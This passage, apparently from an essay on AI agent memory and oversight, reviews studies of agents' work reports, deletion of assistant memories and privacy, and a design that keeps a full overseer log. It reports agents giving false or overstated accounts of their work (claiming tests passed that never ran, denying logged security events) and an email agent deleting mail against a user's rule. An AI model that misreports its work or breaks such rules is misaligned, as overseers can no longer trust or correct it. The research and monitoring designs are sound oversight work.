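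omission = (actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to) / (all actions in the log).

On average, the share of actions omitted was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims, so a report had to leave things out, but the omissions left little to check. Another model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone and scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Some reports also made claims that had no basis in the log, including one that all tests had passed when the agent had never run any.

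Agents abandoned about a quarter of their planned steps, and the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Bartlett's readers likewise recalled stories as closer to what they expected. The measure of resemblance is coarse, because it compares only types of action and most reports make few claims. It also doesn't show that any particular claim was false.

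Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did check individual claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). They also analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated how well the task had gone. One agent fixed a program and reported that the new version was running and healthy, but the health check was for the old version. These reports also came from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent, and other kinds of agent may do better or worse.

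Poor memory doesn't explain most of these errors. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which agents ran into a security problem. The agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, and some of those reports denied events that independent logs had recorded. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that showing agents the true activity log before they reported lowered the share of false reports only from 80 to 71 percent in one class of cases.

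This weakens the argument against forgetting. People need a record of an agent's actions that the agent didn't write, because improving the agent's memory won't reliably give them an account of what it did.

### What assistants remember about their users

Consumer chatbots now keep memories of their users. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) describe the usual forms as a user profile, summaries of past conversations, and a searchable store of the conversations themselves. A chatbot asked for dinner ideas may retrieve an old note about a gluten allergy.

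Some of these notes are guesses. If the same user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, the assistant might wrongly conclude that the user is no longer allergic. Once saved, the mistake affects later recommendations. Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to such mistakes, and that California treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. An assistant's inferences about a user can therefore fall under the same rules as the information the user gave it.

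*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies' descriptions of memory have changed. In February 2024 OpenAI presented memory as a way for users to avoid repeating information. In April 2025 the head of Microsoft AI wrote that the Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are." In March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. Its demonstration showed a profile that software had put together from remarks in months of conversations. A user who moves such a profile has copies at two companies and must delete both to remove it.

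Even within one system, deleting a memory may leave copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, so a single remark can end up in several notes and summaries. Version 2.2.1 of the memory program mem0 also saves the text of a deleted memory in a history table.

### A deleted secret that the assistant can still work out

Suppose Anna Berg tells her assistant that she has Huntington's disease, then asks it to forget. The assistant deletes her message and every note based on it. But its memory may still contain reminders about genetic counselling and questions about her father's illness, which together could reveal the diagnosis.

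In October 2026, *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues) measured this problem with 456 invented secrets hidden in fifteen invented conversation histories. Each history covered one to three months, and the average length was 2,893 turns. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. Even without that message, someone could work out the secret from a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, a dinner she attended with her husband, and a staff list that gives his job. Two turns support each of these four links, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations of four turns reveal the secret.

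Let *D* be the turns that state the secret and *S* any smallest set of other turns that implies it. Deleting a set of turns *X* removes the secret only if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

The program has to delete the original message and break every combination. In the example, deleting both turns behind any one link is enough, but the program has to find them among thousands.

Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. They first deleted the turns that stated the secret, along with everything derived from them. Then they had the model delete ten more turns from twenty that a search had found. The table gives the percentage of secrets that the assistant could still answer a question about using its own search, and the percentage that the same model could work out when given all the surviving evidence. The ranges cover the four models.

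| What the memory stores | Message deleted: assistant answers | Message deleted: evidence suffices | Ten more deleted: assistant answers | Ten more deleted: evidence suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, searched by turn | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Full text, searched by session | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| Full text and daily summaries | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Rewritten narratives | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
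| Summaries without the full text | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

An assistant that can't answer a question may therefore not have forgotten the answer. In one run with the first design, the assistant could answer questions about 10.3 percent of the secrets after all the deletions, but 44.3 percent could be recovered from the remaining evidence. Its own search missed (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or 77 percent, of the recoverable secrets. Berg might ask the assistant about her illness, get no answer, and wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

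The main difficulty was finding the evidence, because the search selected turns that resembled the user's request, and a staff list doesn't resemble a request to forget a contract. In a smaller test, letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty turns instead of twenty lowered the share of recoverable secrets by 12 to 24 percentage points.

These figures don't show how often real secrets survive deletion. The researchers designed every secret so that other turns would reveal it, but many real secrets are harder to infer from the rest of a conversation. They also gave the model exactly the evidence it needed, which an intruder would have to find first. Still, the full text caused much of the problem, since secrets survived well even in designs that wrote no summaries.

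Deleting every conversation after a month would have an advantage here, because it would remove the trail without anyone having to find it. But it would also remove instructions such as "Ask me before deleting anything", so the system needs to keep a user's standing instructions longer than her other remarks.

### A full record for the overseer and a partial one for the agent

Developers could separate the memory an agent acts on from the record people use to check on it, though both arguments about forgetting assume the two are the same. An overseer, such as the user or a company's security staff, would keep a complete log, while the agent worked from a lossy memory that lasted only as long as its task required. This may be feasible because, as DeChant argues, developers can withhold an agent's own history more easily than other information. An agent with internet access can look up almost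 any public fact, but its history isn't public.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a working design for the overseer's record. Programs outside the agent record its commands and tool calls in logs that it can read but not change. After each session, another program compares the logs with the agent's own account and flags any action that appears in only one of the two. To limit the agent's memory as well, developers would have to stop it from reading old logs.

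A full record makes it practical to check an agent's reports. Yang and colleagues built a program on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The record shows which commands the agent ran but not why, so the only account of the agent's reasons is still its own.

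The agent's half of the proposal has weaker support. None of these experiments tested whether a lossy memory makes long deceptions or user profiles less likely. An agent can also relearn much of its past from the files and email it works with. The agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments, for example, could recover their progress from disk. Forgetting may also make the overseer's job harder. An agent that fills the gaps in its memory will make more false statements about its work, and an overseer who finds a mismatch will have trouble telling whether the agent lied or confabulated. To avoid this, the agent would need to say when it has no record of something, or a program could write the report directly from the log.

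The user's instructions should not depend on the agent's lossy memory. A list that the user writes and the agent can't edit would meet DeChant's fourth principle, and the experiments with separate lists suggest that it would usually work. But in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was restated. Deleting mail is easy to identify, so the email program could refuse the command until the user approves it, which would enforce the rule even if the agent had forgotten it.

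The proposal's biggest drawback is the loss of privacy. An email agent's complete log contains every message it has opened, including messages from people who never agreed to have them recorded. DeChant warns that people could use an agent's memories to spy on their households, companies to collect information about customers, and governments to look for dissent. All of them would learn more from a central log than from the agent's own partial memory. Berg's diagnosis would be as hard to remove from the log as from an assistant's memory, and removing it would leave gaps in the record of what the agent did.

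A narrower log would reduce this drawback. To check whether the agent asked before deleting anything, the overseer needs the instruction, the time of each deletion, and the user's approvals, but not the text of the mail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly argues that different questions about agent tests require different parts of the record, and that detecting cheating requires the full set of instructions. But a claim such as "I deleted only advertisements" is harder to check without the messages. The overseer could keep the text of the messages for a few weeks, in case of a complaint, and the list of actions for longer.

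The effect of a log on a user's privacy also depends on who oversees the agent. A user who runs an agent on her own computer can keep the log there and read it herself. If her employer runs the agent, the company can use the log to read her correspondence as well as to check the agent's work.
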